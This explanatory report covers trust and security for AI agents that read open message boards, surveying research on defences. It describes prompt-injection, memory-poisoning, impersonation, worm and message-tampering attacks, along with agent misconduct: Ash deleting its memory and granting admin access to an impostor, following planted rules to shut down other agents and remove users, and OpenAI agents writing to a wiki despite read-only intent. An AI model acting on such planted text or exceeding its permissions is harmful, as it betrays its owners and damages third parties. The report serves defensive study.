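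Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a planted email stays in an agent's memory and, when the user mentions a subject such as health or money, makes the agent forward the user's message to the attacker. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in up to 80% of cases on the four main models. With PerMIT and an automated verifier, it never succeeded. Even when the confirmation screen accepted everything, the attack succeeded in at most 10% of cases, so most of the protection apparently didn't depend on the verifier's decisions. The reported rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 cases per setup, and zero successes in 20 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

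The automated verifiers also rejected between 8% and 32% of legitimate requests. In tests on ordinary tasks, agents needed roughly one confirmation per task. A person who has to answer that often may start approving requests without reading them, and PerMIT would then treat the attacker's text as trusted. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure how long people would spend on these decisions.

They also found a programming mistake in one of the benchmark's existing defences, a rule meant to stop an agent from sending email after reading untrusted text. The search tool recorded the untrusted reading in one place, but the email tool checked another. With one model, two of 20 attacks succeeded. As with the document routes in mcp-memory-service, the rule was sound but one part of the program didn't apply it.

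PerMIT can also share memories between users. A memory that enough people have confirmed becomes available to everyone without another check, unless somebody disputes it, in which case a panel of later users decides. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a poisoned memory would pass with a probability of at most 0.9% per attempt if it needs ten confirmations, the attacker controls two identities, and each honest reviewer detects the poison at least 60% of the time. The part of this figure that comes from ordinary confirmations is

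(1 − 0.6)¹⁰⁻² = 0.4⁸ ≈ 0.07%

and the rest comes from the panel. An attacker with ten identities could supply all the confirmations, and the first part would rise to 0.4⁰, or 100%. Sharing therefore depends on somebody certifying that each identity belongs to a different user.

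## Experiments on how agents treat messages from unknown senders

Without a monitor such as TMA-NM or PerMIT, the model decides whether to treat a message as true and act on it. Researchers have tested how models respond to impostors, "verified" labels, persuasive wording and altered messages. Some models never acted on an unproven claim, while others nearly always did.

### An impostor with the owner's display name

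In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let twenty AI researchers try to break six OpenClaw agents over two weeks. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat platform Discord. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

To impersonate the owner of an agent called Ash, one researcher changed their Discord display name to the owner's name, "Chris". This failed in the channel where Ash had already refused the researcher's requests, because Ash checked the account's ID, which stays the same when the display name changes. The researcher then opened a new private channel as Chris. Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation there and accepted the name and the tone of the messages as proof of identity. It deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the researcher administrative access.

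Shapira and colleagues wanted to find weaknesses, not measure how common they are, so they don't report how often agents accepted a display name as proof of identity. Several researchers posed as an owner and failed before one succeeded. The agent Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, so its mistake doesn't show whether the Claude agents would have made it too.

An owner could prevent this attack by putting their Discord ID in the agent's permanent instructions. That works because Discord authenticates its accounts. Technocore has no such ID for unsigned messages, so an agent there could not check the sender this way.

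In another test, a researcher emailed the two Claude agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that somebody had stolen his Discord and email accounts. Both agents refused to believe it. They asked the owner's Discord account for confirmation, and the owner confirmed his identity, as a thief in control of the account would also have done. The agents also reassured each other, but both relied on the same account, so their agreement added little. They rejected every other form of proof the researcher offered, so an owner who really had lost his accounts couldn't have convinced them either.

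Agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, so attackers often didn't need to impersonate anyone. One agent gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who claimed to be short of time. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number but then forwarded the whole email that contained it. But an agent also recognised hidden commands in encoded text and in an image, and rejected more than 14 attempts that used fake administrator tags. The agents seem to have been better at spotting text that looked like an attack than at refusing an ordinary request from the wrong person. On a board where agents ask each other for help, an attacker can easily make a request look ordinary.

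One case resembles the overwriting of a Technocore note. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a document of rules for its Discord server and to save a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added new rules. Ash followed them, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from the server. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

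### What a "verified" label changes

Moltbook marks some posts as verified, and Technocore shows a key beside a signed message, but to a model these marks are just more text. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to such text in simulated tasks. For example, a message might tell an agent that somebody has approved a $100 expense claim. The agent can pay, ask for confirmation or do nothing.

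Each of the 60 tasks had two versions, one in which the approval was real and one in which it wasn't. The model saw the same text in both, so it had no way to tell them apart, and the test measured only how readily it acted on a claim. The researchers varied what the message showed about its sender: nothing, authoritative wording, a verified identity, credentials that were out of date or didn't cover the action, or irrelevant details in a similar format. With three models, this made

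60 tasks × 2 versions × 5 treatments × 3 models = 1,800 calls

The table shows how often each model chose the risky action, such as paying, when the approval was false. The last column comes from a separate 48-task test in which the message came with an invalid proof of approval.

| Model | Unsigned claim | Sender shown as verified | Invalid proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
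| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 0.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 50% | 0% | 52.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.3% | 98.3% | 54.2% |

The label didn't change Claude's or Llama's results, but Claude's rate couldn't fall any further and Llama's could hardly rise. With the label, Nemotron stopped acting on false claims, but it also acted 56.7 percentage points less often when the approval was real. The label therefore made it less likely to act without making it any better at detecting false claims. Irrelevant details raised Nemotron's rate to 83.3%. It may have been reacting to the extra text rather than to the word "verified".

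A verified sender doesn't necessarily have permission to approve a payment, so a model may be right to ignore identity alone. In an earlier test with 24 tasks, Zhu and colleagues gave the sender both an authenticated identity and the authority to approve. Claude and Nemotron then acted on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often, and their rate of acting on true claims rose by about the same amount. An impostor may therefore gain a lot by writing a convincing statement that they are verified and authorized.

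*The Envelope Layer* (2026) found a related weakness in the labels that surround a message, such as its stated source. Attacks succeeded more often when the forged labels were realistic, even though the agent's instructions described all incoming content as untrusted. This result applies to unverified labels, not signed ones.

### Checking the proof outside the model

In the test with invalid proofs, the payment tool itself checked each proof before acting. Nemotron and Llama requested the risky action in more than half the cases, but the tool never carried it out. The researchers had programmed the tool to reject invalid proofs, so this result was guaranteed. The check is still useful to an operator because it gives the same protection whichever model makes the request.

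Zhu and colleagues introduced ten kinds of defect into the proofs, and only one, replaying an outdated proof, clearly reduced requests in at least three models. The reduction was 73 points for GPT-5.4, 40 for Claude, 33 for Nemotron and 3 for Llama. A model can recognize an old date by reading it, but it can't tell a forged signature from a real one that way. This is another reason for writers on Technocore to include the date in a signed message.

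The tool can't tell whether a properly signed claim is true. The paper therefore measures a rule by the smallest number of signers an attacker has to control:

κ(x) = min |Q|

Here x is the action, and Q is any group of signers whose joint approval the tool accepts. κ is 1 if one signature is enough, and 2 if the tool requires two out of three named people. In a test with Llama on 80 tasks, false claims never got through when the attacker controlled too few signers and always got through when it controlled enough.

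The formula is valid only if different parties hold the keys. One person can hold many keys on Bulletin or Technocore, so the operator would have to choose the three signers beforehand.

*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) examines the same limit when one agent hands a job to another. The first agent passes on a list of the user's requirements, and software checks the finished work against it. Without a signature, an attacker can add a requirement and the software will enforce it. Signing the list prevents this, but it also protects any mistakes the list already contained. *Signed but Not Safe* proposes attaching a quotation from the user's request to each item and checking that the quotation is exact. In one setting, this check and a format check removed 10 of 149 items. An exact quotation doesn't guarantee that the requirement is right, so users are advised to confirm the list when the stakes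 are high. Agents also can't summarise a signed list for each other, because any change invalidates the signature.

### A reminder of an earlier agreement

An attacker may not need to lie about their identity. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) studied persuasion by senders whose identities were genuine. In the simulated task, an agent prepares a short brief about an event or a resource with help from other agents. One of them then asks it to publish the brief, which its user hasn't approved. All the agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the study covered 1,260 episodes.

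The first comparison added a claim of authority, such as "As the verification coordinator, I certify this figure." It made no observed difference in 60 matched pairs. The agents never marked an unsupported fact as verified, with or without the claim, although 60 pairs are too few to rule out a small effect. They always asked to publish without permission, even when the sender claimed no authority, so the experiment can't show whether claims of authority make such requests more likely.

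The agent had agreed only to prepare the brief and get it checked. When the sender cited this agreement as a reason to publish, unauthorised requests rose from 26 out of 60 to 58 out of 60. On a public board, an attacker could look for a promise an agent had made and claim that it covered more than it did.

Boots also tested two ways of helping the agents, with 80 attacks in each condition:

| What the agent received | Unauthorised requests |
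|---|---|
| The sender's authenticated identity | 47.5% |
| The same, plus the history of each report | 76.25% |
| Checks of the evidence and the user's permission | 15% |

Showing agents where a report came from made them less safe. A detailed history may have made the report look more reliable, but the experiment doesn't show why. In the last condition, the agents received both instructions to check and the results of trusted checks, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Separate software enforced the user's permissions throughout, as in the payment test.

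### Text placed in a shared channel

An attacker on Technocore can only add text and hope that agents read it. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (May 2026), Zha and Wang tested attackers with the same limited access to group chats and shared documents. They set up agents on three open-source frameworks in isolated test systems. The attack succeeded on all three and spread to other agents without further action by the attacker. Zha and Wang don't name the frameworks because they were still working with the developers on fixes.

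Agents running on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with the attack 100% of the time. Zha and Wang leave detailed measurements to a later version of the paper, and the 100% rate is hard to interpret without the number of trials. Five successes in five trials, for example, would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 55%. Neither model was among the strongest available in May 2026, and stronger ones might respond differently.

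Experiments on one framework also tested removing the agent's permission to write files or send messages. Removing either permission limited the attack, but only removing both stopped it, and the agent then couldn't do its normal work.

Their defence tracks untrusted text and restricts what an agent may do after reading it. It blocked every attack they had demonstrated, and they report that agents could still do ordinary tasks, but they tested it on only one of the three frameworks. A mathematical proof extends the result to any number of agents, provided the software labels untrusted text correctly and no text bypasses it.

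The defence would be awkward on a message board. It restricts sending messages to other agents, so an agent that had just read a stranger's question might not be allowed to answer it. An operator could exempt replies, but an attacker could then try to use them to spread the attack.

### Altered messages and A-Trust

Attackers can also change messages that honest agents send each other. He, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *To trust or not to trust* on groups of four to six agents that solved physics, programming, reasoning and maths problems together. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The attacker intercepted messages to one agent and rewrote them to make the group refuse its task. This worked in 74% to 95% of cases, depending on the problems and how the agents were connected.

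Client-side signatures would reveal such changes if the recipient knew the sender's key and checked them. He and colleagues instead judge each message by its content. Their method, A-Trust, uses a model's attention weights, numbers that describe how strongly the model draws on each earlier piece of text as it processes the next:

1. An open model reads the message together with the task and the earlier conversation. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 32 "attention heads" that compute separate weights.
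2. For each head in each layer, the software combines the weights α₁ to αₙ for the n tokens of the message into one number, (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)^(1/n).
3. It averages these numbers across the layers, which leaves 32 numbers per message.
4. Six simple statistical models turn the 32 numbers into six probabilities, one for each way in which a message can be untrustworthy.
5. If any probability exceeds its threshold, the software blocks the message.

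The researchers built a dataset of more than 20,000 messages to train and test the method. Each untrustworthy message in it has exactly one kind of fault. They took the factual errors and biased statements from existing collections and had GPT-4o write the rest. These are the results for each dimension on that dataset:

| Dimension | Faulty messages detected | Other messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
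| Relevance to the task | 99% | 2% |
| Clarity | 98% | 9% |
| Quality of the language | 95% | 6% |
| Logical consistency | 95% | 9% |
| Bias | 93% | 10% |
| Factual accuracy | 91% | 33% |

A-Trust performs worst at detecting factual errors, probably because a small model doesn't contain enough knowledge to detect them all. In uncertain cases, the system therefore uses another model to check the message with Google Search.

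In the tests with groups of agents, A-Trust detected 77% to 90% of malicious messages across four kinds of attack and wrongly flagged 7% to 10% of messages when there was no attack. With A-Trust, the interception attack's success rate fell to between 14% and 25%. Asking GPT-4o to rate the messages worked less well and took about 12 seconds per message, compared with 0.4 seconds for A-Trust. A-Trust also worked when the agents ran on GPT-4o, because a separate copy of Llama scored the messages. Operators can therefore use it with a commercial model whose attention weights they can't see.

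But none of the six dimensions covers who wrote the message or whether the writer has the authority to say it. If a stranger posts "release approved" under the maintainer's name, the message is relevant, clear and grammatical. A-Trust might flag it as factually wrong, but a web search is unlikely to show whether a private project has approved its release.

He and colleagues also didn't test attackers who try to evade the system. They argue that such attackers would need access to it, which they consider unrealistic. But an attacker without that access could run the same open model, train a similar scorer on the published dataset and rewrite a message until it passes. The study doesn't show how well that would work.

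A second part of the system removes any agent that has had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the latest 20 queries. It removed every attacker and no honest agents. On an open service, an attacker could return under a new name and have another 20 queries before the system removed it again.

### From the laboratory to an open service

Attack success rates in experiments depend on the attacker, the agent's tools and the task. Under the strictest checks in the persuasion study, the same model made unauthorised requests in 27.5% of the event briefings and 2.5% of the resource briefings. Neither figure can predict what a different agent will do on Moltbook.

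Attackers on a public service can also keep trying. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.8%, GPT-5.4's rate in the test with invalid proofs, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 55%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model that rejects one message will often reject similar ones. But attackers can also learn from each failure, as the researchers who impersonated Ash's owner may have done.

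False alarms become a bigger problem when attacks are rare. In the interception experiments, an attacker was always present. Suppose instead that 10 out of 1,000 messages on a board are malicious, and that a filter flags 80% of these and 8% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 8 malicious messages and 79 harmless ones. Since about ten in eleven flagged messages are harmless, an operator who reviews them may stop checking them.

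Attacks that often succeed in the laboratory may seldom cause harm in use, because an agent may never see the attacker's post, may have no access to anything valuable, or may use a tool that rejects the request. Zhu and colleagues state that their simulated tasks don't show how often agents fail this way in real systems. Measuring how often harm occurs would require records from deployed agents, including records of failed attacks.

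The results also become outdated as developers release new models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, the newest models named in these experiments, almost never acted on invalid proofs. But those tests involved false approvals, not hidden commands on a web page, and the next version of either model may behave differently. An operator who switches models should repeat the tests with the agent's own tools and tasks.

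The way an attack works generalizes to other settings better than its success rate does. Ash lost its evidence about who was writing when the conversation moved to a new channel. Any agent that starts each session without its earlier history lacks the same evidence every time it opens a public page.

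## How agents and operators can decide what to trust

An agent that reads an open service usually can't find out who wrote the text, but it may still have to decide whether to use that text. Suppose a company's agent needs software that extracts text from invoices. In a public Technocore room, posts under ten names recommend a free package called pdf-quick, and one of the posts includes a command that installs it.

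### Four steps for the reader

1. Treat the text as data. The agent notes that ten names recommend pdf-quick. It doesn't run the command, because neither its user nor its operator gave it.
2. Ask who checked what. Technocore's server checks at most that a writer holds a certain key. Nobody there has checked the package.
3. Verify the claim elsewhere. The agent looks for evidence about pdf-quick that the people in the room don't control.
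4. Match the action to the loss if the text is false. Mentioning the package to the user risks little, whereas installing it on a server that holds customer records risks a lot.

The first step still lets an agent act on some requests it reads. Qu and colleagues propose that every action should trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user, and that a user can delegate. If the user says "follow this recipe", the agent may carry out its steps, but the recipe can't authorise anything else. An agent that answers questions on a public board can work the same way. Its operator has told it to answer questions, so it may answer a stranger's question about invoices but may not hand over its configuration file if a stranger requests it.

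In the third step, the agent chooses where to look. A link in the post leads wherever the writer wants, and a search for the post's exact wording may find more posts by the same person. The agent could instead find the package in a software directory that its operator has approved and compare the download's hash with the published one. If the hashes match, the agent has the file the author published, but that file may still be unsafe. Qu and colleagues cite an audit that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 add-ons for agents.

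Some claims can't be verified in public. If a post reads "release approved" under the maintainer's name, the agent has to ask the maintainer, using contact details it had before reading the post. If it has none, it should report the post to its user as unconfirmed.

### Ten names or one writer

Whether it is reasonable to skip the third step when ten names agree depends on how many people are behind those names.

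Assume that the agent starts with even odds that pdf-quick is safe, and that each independent report doubles the odds. Ten independent reports then give

1 × 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1

If one writer runs all ten names, there is only one report, and the odds are 2 to 1.

Now let G be the gain from installing a safe package and L the loss from installing a malicious one. If p is the probability that the package is safe, installing it is worthwhile on average only if

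p × G > (1 − p) × L

or, rearranged, if the odds p/(1 − p) are greater than L/G. With a loss 99 times the gain, the odds have to be better than 99 to 1, which means that p has to be above 99%.

| Who wrote the ten reports | Odds that the package is safe | Probability | Average result of installing it, if G = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent people | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% | Gain of 0.9 |
| One person | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | Loss of 32.3 |

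Seven independent reports would have been enough, since 2⁷ is 128. Any number of names run by one person would not.

The agent normally doesn't know which row it is in, and even a slight suspicion makes a large difference. Assume that an honest person recommends a safe package 80% of the time and an unsafe one 40% of the time, which gives the same factor of two. Assume also that there is a 1% chance that one such person wrote all ten reports. The odds are then

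(0.99 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.99 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.01 × 0.4) ≈ 28 to 1

so the agent shouldn't install the package. The reason is that ten independent people would all recommend an unsafe package only about once in 9,500 times. When the package is unsafe and all ten names recommend it, a single writer is by far the likelier explanation. The agent can rely on the ten reports only if the chance of a single writer is below about one in 400, and on a service where names are free there is rarely any basis for such confidence.

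Even 2 to 1 is too high if the writer is dishonest. If someone would post the ten recommendations whether or not the package was safe, the posts are no evidence of safety, and the odds stay even. If people mostly do this for malicious packages, the posts make it less likely that the package is safe. Ten honest writers may also not be independent, for instance if they have all read the same article or run on the same model.

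An agent will seldom have exact figures for any of this, but the calculation still shows what would have to be true for the action to make sense. It also shows that reducing the potential loss can work better than collecting more opinions. If the agent first tries pdf-quick on an isolated machine with invented invoices, the harm from a malicious package might be no greater than the benefit from a good one. Odds of 2 to 1 would then justify the trial, but not installing the package on the server afterwards.

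### Why a known sender may still be wrong

Knowing that a message came from a colleague's agent and not from a stranger would help. But a signature shows only which key signed the message, and even an honest colleague's agent may have made a mistake or been misled by a web page.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), an October 2026 paper from Cygnux Labs, gives the example of agent A asking agent B to refund $120 on order 81. A adds that Alice has approved refunds of up to $200 for this order and that the refund tests passed. A's signature on the message is valid even if either claim is wrong, and B still pays the refund.

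PCM stands for Proof-Carrying Messages. Under this protocol, the sender attaches records of what happened, and another program keeps those records:

1. Each time A wants to use a tool, it asks a separate program called the signer. The signer holds all the keys and records the call in an append-only log that A can't write to.
2. For important calls, a program outside A's control runs the tool and reports the result. If A runs the tool itself, the signer marks the result as A's own report.
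3. When A writes to B, it attaches the log records for each claim, with a short chain of hashes that proves they are in the log. The signer signs the whole message.
4. B's software checks the signature and the records against keys that B's operator chose in advance. It doesn't have to contact A or the signer.
5. The software rates each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on A's own report is never proven.

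Permissions work similarly. In this example, Alice's approval creates a grant for refunds on order 81, up to $200, for one hour. An agent allowed to pass a grant on can narrow it but never widen it. If A asks for a $500 refund under this grant, B's software rejects the message, however persuasive the text is.

Much of the protocol deals with records that are genuine but misleading. Agents name their own tool calls, so A could ask Alice to approve a call named "refund-81-approved" that only reads a file, and later present her approval as permission for a refund. PCM requires A to include the record of what Alice was asked to approve. A could also run its tests with the command "pytest || true", which reports success even when the tests fail. PCM rejects any claim based on such a command.

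### How PCM performed

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages built from tool calls that had really run. Of these, 712 contained lies, such as invented approvals, edited records, replayed messages and expired grants. The table shows how many lies a receiver would accept under different checks:

| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing, as in plain A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents | 712 |
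| The sender's signature on the web request, with replay checks, as in Web Bot Auth | 682 |
| The PCM signer's signature, without the records | 643 |
| Signed permissions for purchases (AP2) | 504 |
| AP2, web request signatures and receipts from a public log, all together | 365 |
| All of PCM | 10 |

Web Bot Auth, which Bulletin uses, caught only 30 lies, all of them replays, because it isn't meant to check whether a message is true.

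The ten lies that PCM accepted had all been true earlier. In five, the sender cited a passing test run, although somebody had since changed the code and the tests had then failed. In the other five, the sender cited an old version of a file after overwriting it.

Ghosh set four targets before the test, and PCM missed two of them, which were to accept no lies and to rate at least 99% of honest, well-documented claims as proven. It rated 76 of 78 such claims (97.4%) as proven. In the other two cases, an agent truthfully said it had reached a website, but the site had answered that the page didn't exist, and the log recorded this as a failure. PCM met the other two targets because it never treated an agent's own report as proof, and two separately written programs gave the same verdict on every message.

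These results are encouraging, but Ghosh designed both the protocol and the lies. In the first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies. Ghosh then fixed several flaws that the run exposed and repeated the test on a larger version of the same dataset, so the final figure partly reflects lies that PCM had already been adjusted to catch. The results for the other protocols come from models that Ghosh built from their specifications, not from the actual software. AP2 deals with purchases, so it was very unlikely to catch a lie about test results.

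### What PCM can't establish

A valid record shows that something happened, but things may have changed since. Ghosh suggests that receivers refuse records older than a limit they set, or older than the last change they know about. For a file, the receiver can compare the hash in the record with the hash of the file it has. A record that the tests passed also doesn't show that they tested anything important.

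The receiver has to trust the signer too. This is the main obstacle on an open service, because a stranger can run a signer that records whatever they like. B's operator would have to decide beforehand whose signers to accept, much as Louck's defence for agent memory requires the operator to choose the trusted sources. PCM therefore suits companies that already work together. It can't make a stranger's post on Moltbook credible or show that ten accounts belong to ten different people.

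A PCM message with one claim is typically 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes long, which would fit in a Technocore note but not in a Technocore message. Checking it takes about a millisecond, but a fetch-only agent can't run the check.

### Duties of whoever deploys an agent

A model may follow the four steps one day and skip them the next, so the operator should build as much of the procedure as possible into the software around it.

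The operator's first duty is to keep secrets out of posts. Agents on Moltbook sent each other working access keys, and telling a model not to do this is not enough. It is safer to keep the key from the model and have a separate program add it when the agent calls the service that needs it. But the model has to read some sensitive text, such as a customer's complaint. Qu and colleagues recommend marking such text when the agent reads it, keeping the mark in later sessions, and blocking any tool call that would send it to an unapproved destination. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to debug a program and email a report. The agent loads passwords from a file while debugging and later includes them in the report. A simple filter that searches outgoing messages for known secrets would catch this accident, but it would miss a key that an attacker had got the model to spell backwards.

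The operator should also keep the model that reads strangers' text separate from powerful tools. Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet*, a copy of a checklist from the software security organisation OWASP, suggests using a separate model call to validate or summarise untrusted material. A free-form summary can pass on a planted instruction, as Louck's experiments on memory showed, so a fixed format is safer. For the invoice task, a reading model with no tools could return only a package name and a version number, and ordinary software could discard anything else. The stranger's command would then not reach the agent that installs packages.

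An attacker can still choose which package name ends up in the form, so the installing agent needs its own list of permitted packages. Elaborate designs have this gap too. The CaMeL defence works out the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, so planted text can't add a step. Qu and colleagues rated it highly for this in their review of defences, but it doesn't stop biased text from distorting the agent's judgment, and it assumes that the tools are trustworthy.

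Software, not the model, should verify signatures, because a stranger can write "signature valid" in a message. Before the model receives the message, the software should compare the full key with a saved list and check the signature and the nonce. It should then use the result to decide which tools the agent may use, because the model could ignore a label that only it sees. Ghosh similarly recommends that the software drop rejected messages and mark every remaining claim as either proven or only asserted by the sender.

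AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, also advises that agents verify each message's signature before acting on it, because an encrypted connection no longer protects a message once it is waiting in a queue. This advice is for agents in one workflow, whose operator can give out the keys, and it helps little with messages from strangers.

Operators should not let an agent write to outside sites unless someone has given it permission. OpenAI's agents on DSEWiki were supposed to have read-only access. Blocking POST requests isn't enough to ensure this, because a fetch can also write, so an operator who wants an agent only to read should limit which sites it can fetch from.

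If that is too restrictive, the operator can let the agent open only addresses that already appear in search results or in the user's request. This prevents the agent from composing an address that contains a secret. An attacker could still publish one link for each letter of the alphabet and have the agent open them in the order that spells out the secret, so the operator should also limit the number of requests.

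Limits on writing have to cover all of an operator's agents together. OpenAI's agents averaged only about five wiki messages per name, so a limit of ten per agent would have stopped very few of them. A limit of ten per site per day across all the agents would have stopped almost all of them. The operator should also give site owners a working contact address, for example in the "From" field of each request, so that a moderator who finds strange edits knows where to complain.

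### Choices for whoever runs a service

| Who may write | What this excludes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone (open) | Almost nothing | Time spent removing spam, and readers who can't tell writers apart |
| Anyone with a key (signed) | Fetch-only agents, and impostors where readers already know the right key | Signing software for every writer, and identities lost with their keys |
| Anyone who pays or computes (priced) | Some spammers, writers with slow machines or little money, and often fetch-only agents | Delay or expense for every honest newcomer |
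| Registered users (account-based) | People who can't or won't register, and strangers without an account's password or key | Stored credentials and personal data to protect, and lost accounts to restore |
| Only the operator (read-only) | Every outside writer | Corrections and contributions from readers |

An operator can combine these measures, as Bulletin does by requiring both a key and a computation. But only accounts tied to a person or company limit how many identities one party can have, and most small services can't afford the identity checks this requires.

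HUMAN Security, a company that works on verifying agents, describes a longer-term OWASP proposal for a shared registry that links each agent's permanent identifier to its public keys. Nobody else could claim an agent's identifier, and the owner could change or cancel its keys. This would fix two weaknesses of Technocore's key notes, which anyone can rewrite and which offer no way to cancel a stolen key. The registry would not show whether an agent is honest or whether two agents have the same owner.

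### The case for staying open

Open writing has advantages despite the failures in these cases, so it isn't simply a mistake for operators to correct. DSEWiki worked for about 25 years on the principle that a programmer who notices an error can fix it immediately. Many people who would take a minute to make a correction wouldn't register an account to do it. An open service also has no stored keys to leak, unlike Moltbook.

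Some people, such as an employee reporting a fault in their own company's product, can contribute only anonymously. The designers of the OpenPGP keyservers had similar concerns about governments. A fetch-only agent with a useful result may have no way to publish it except through a service that accepts unauthenticated writes.

The danger of an open service depends largely on what its readers do with the text. A bug report with steps to reproduce the bug is useful from anyone, because the reader can try the steps on a test machine. A pointer to an official statistic is also useful from anyone, because the reader can look it up. Approvals, download links and payment details are poorly suited to an open page because their value depends almost entirely on who wrote them.

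An operator can therefore leave some kinds of access to a service open and restrict others. For example, a project could let anyone propose a change to its setup guide but publish the change only after a maintainer signs it. Strangers could then contribute without being able to replace the download link themselves. Somebody would have to read the proposals, and an attacker could delay good changes by submitting thousands of bad ones, but this wouldn't corrupt the guide. If nobody has time to review proposals, a low daily limit on edits and an easy way to restore earlier versions would at least keep the damage small.

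### Current official guidance

OWASP publishes two lists of risks that apply here. OWASP (2025) covers programs that act on their own in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, and OWASP (2026) covers language model software in general in a list dated 3 August. Most of the duties above correspond to at least one of their entries:

| Duty | Closest OWASP risks |
|---|---|
| Keep secrets out of posts | Sensitive information disclosure |
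| Keep strangers' text away from powerful tools | Prompt injection; agent goal hijack |
| Check text before storing it in memory | Memory and context poisoning |
| Verify signatures in code | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| Treat writing to outside sites as a permission | Excessive agency; tool misuse |

TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* says insecure inter-agent communication includes unauthenticated messages that let attackers pose as other agents or insert text. Most posts on Technocore fit this description.

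The agentic list also includes cases where people approve a harmful action because an agent explained it confidently. When a defence falls back on asking the user, the confirmation screen should therefore show the exact command or address, not only the agent's explanation of why it is needed.

The list fits DSEWiki less well because most entries concern an agent that somebody attacks or deceives, whereas OpenAI's agents overran the wiki without any known attacker. The nearest entry is "rogue agents", which covers misaligned and self-directed behaviour. An operator who considers only threats to its own systems could easily overlook the harm its agents do to someone else's website.

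In OWASP's 2026 list of LLM risks, excessive agency (giving a system more abilities or freedom than its task needs) rose from sixth place to third. Prompt injection stayed first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports few recorded cases. Practitioners may be overestimating the risk, or victims may not notice that a stranger's text caused an agent's mistake. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a blog post from the software security company Mend, says the list's leaders advise developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool and to make sure that nothing important breaks when somebody does fool it. Operators can follow this advice without knowing how common the attacks are.

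NIST offers less guidance so far. It is preparing "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system, including one for single agents and another for groups of agents. On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed both only as proposed use cases. The one outline available for comment, from January, covers predictive AI. NIST changed the project's name from COSAiS in October, after an executive order required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so readers may need to search for both names.

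On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, a joint guide from security agencies in five countries. It warns of agents that gain more privileges than intended and of gaps in accountability. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, summarises the guide's main recommendations as building in security controls from the outset and starting with lower-risk tasks. For an agent that will use open services, a sensible first task is to read one public room and report to a person, with no ability to post, install or pay.
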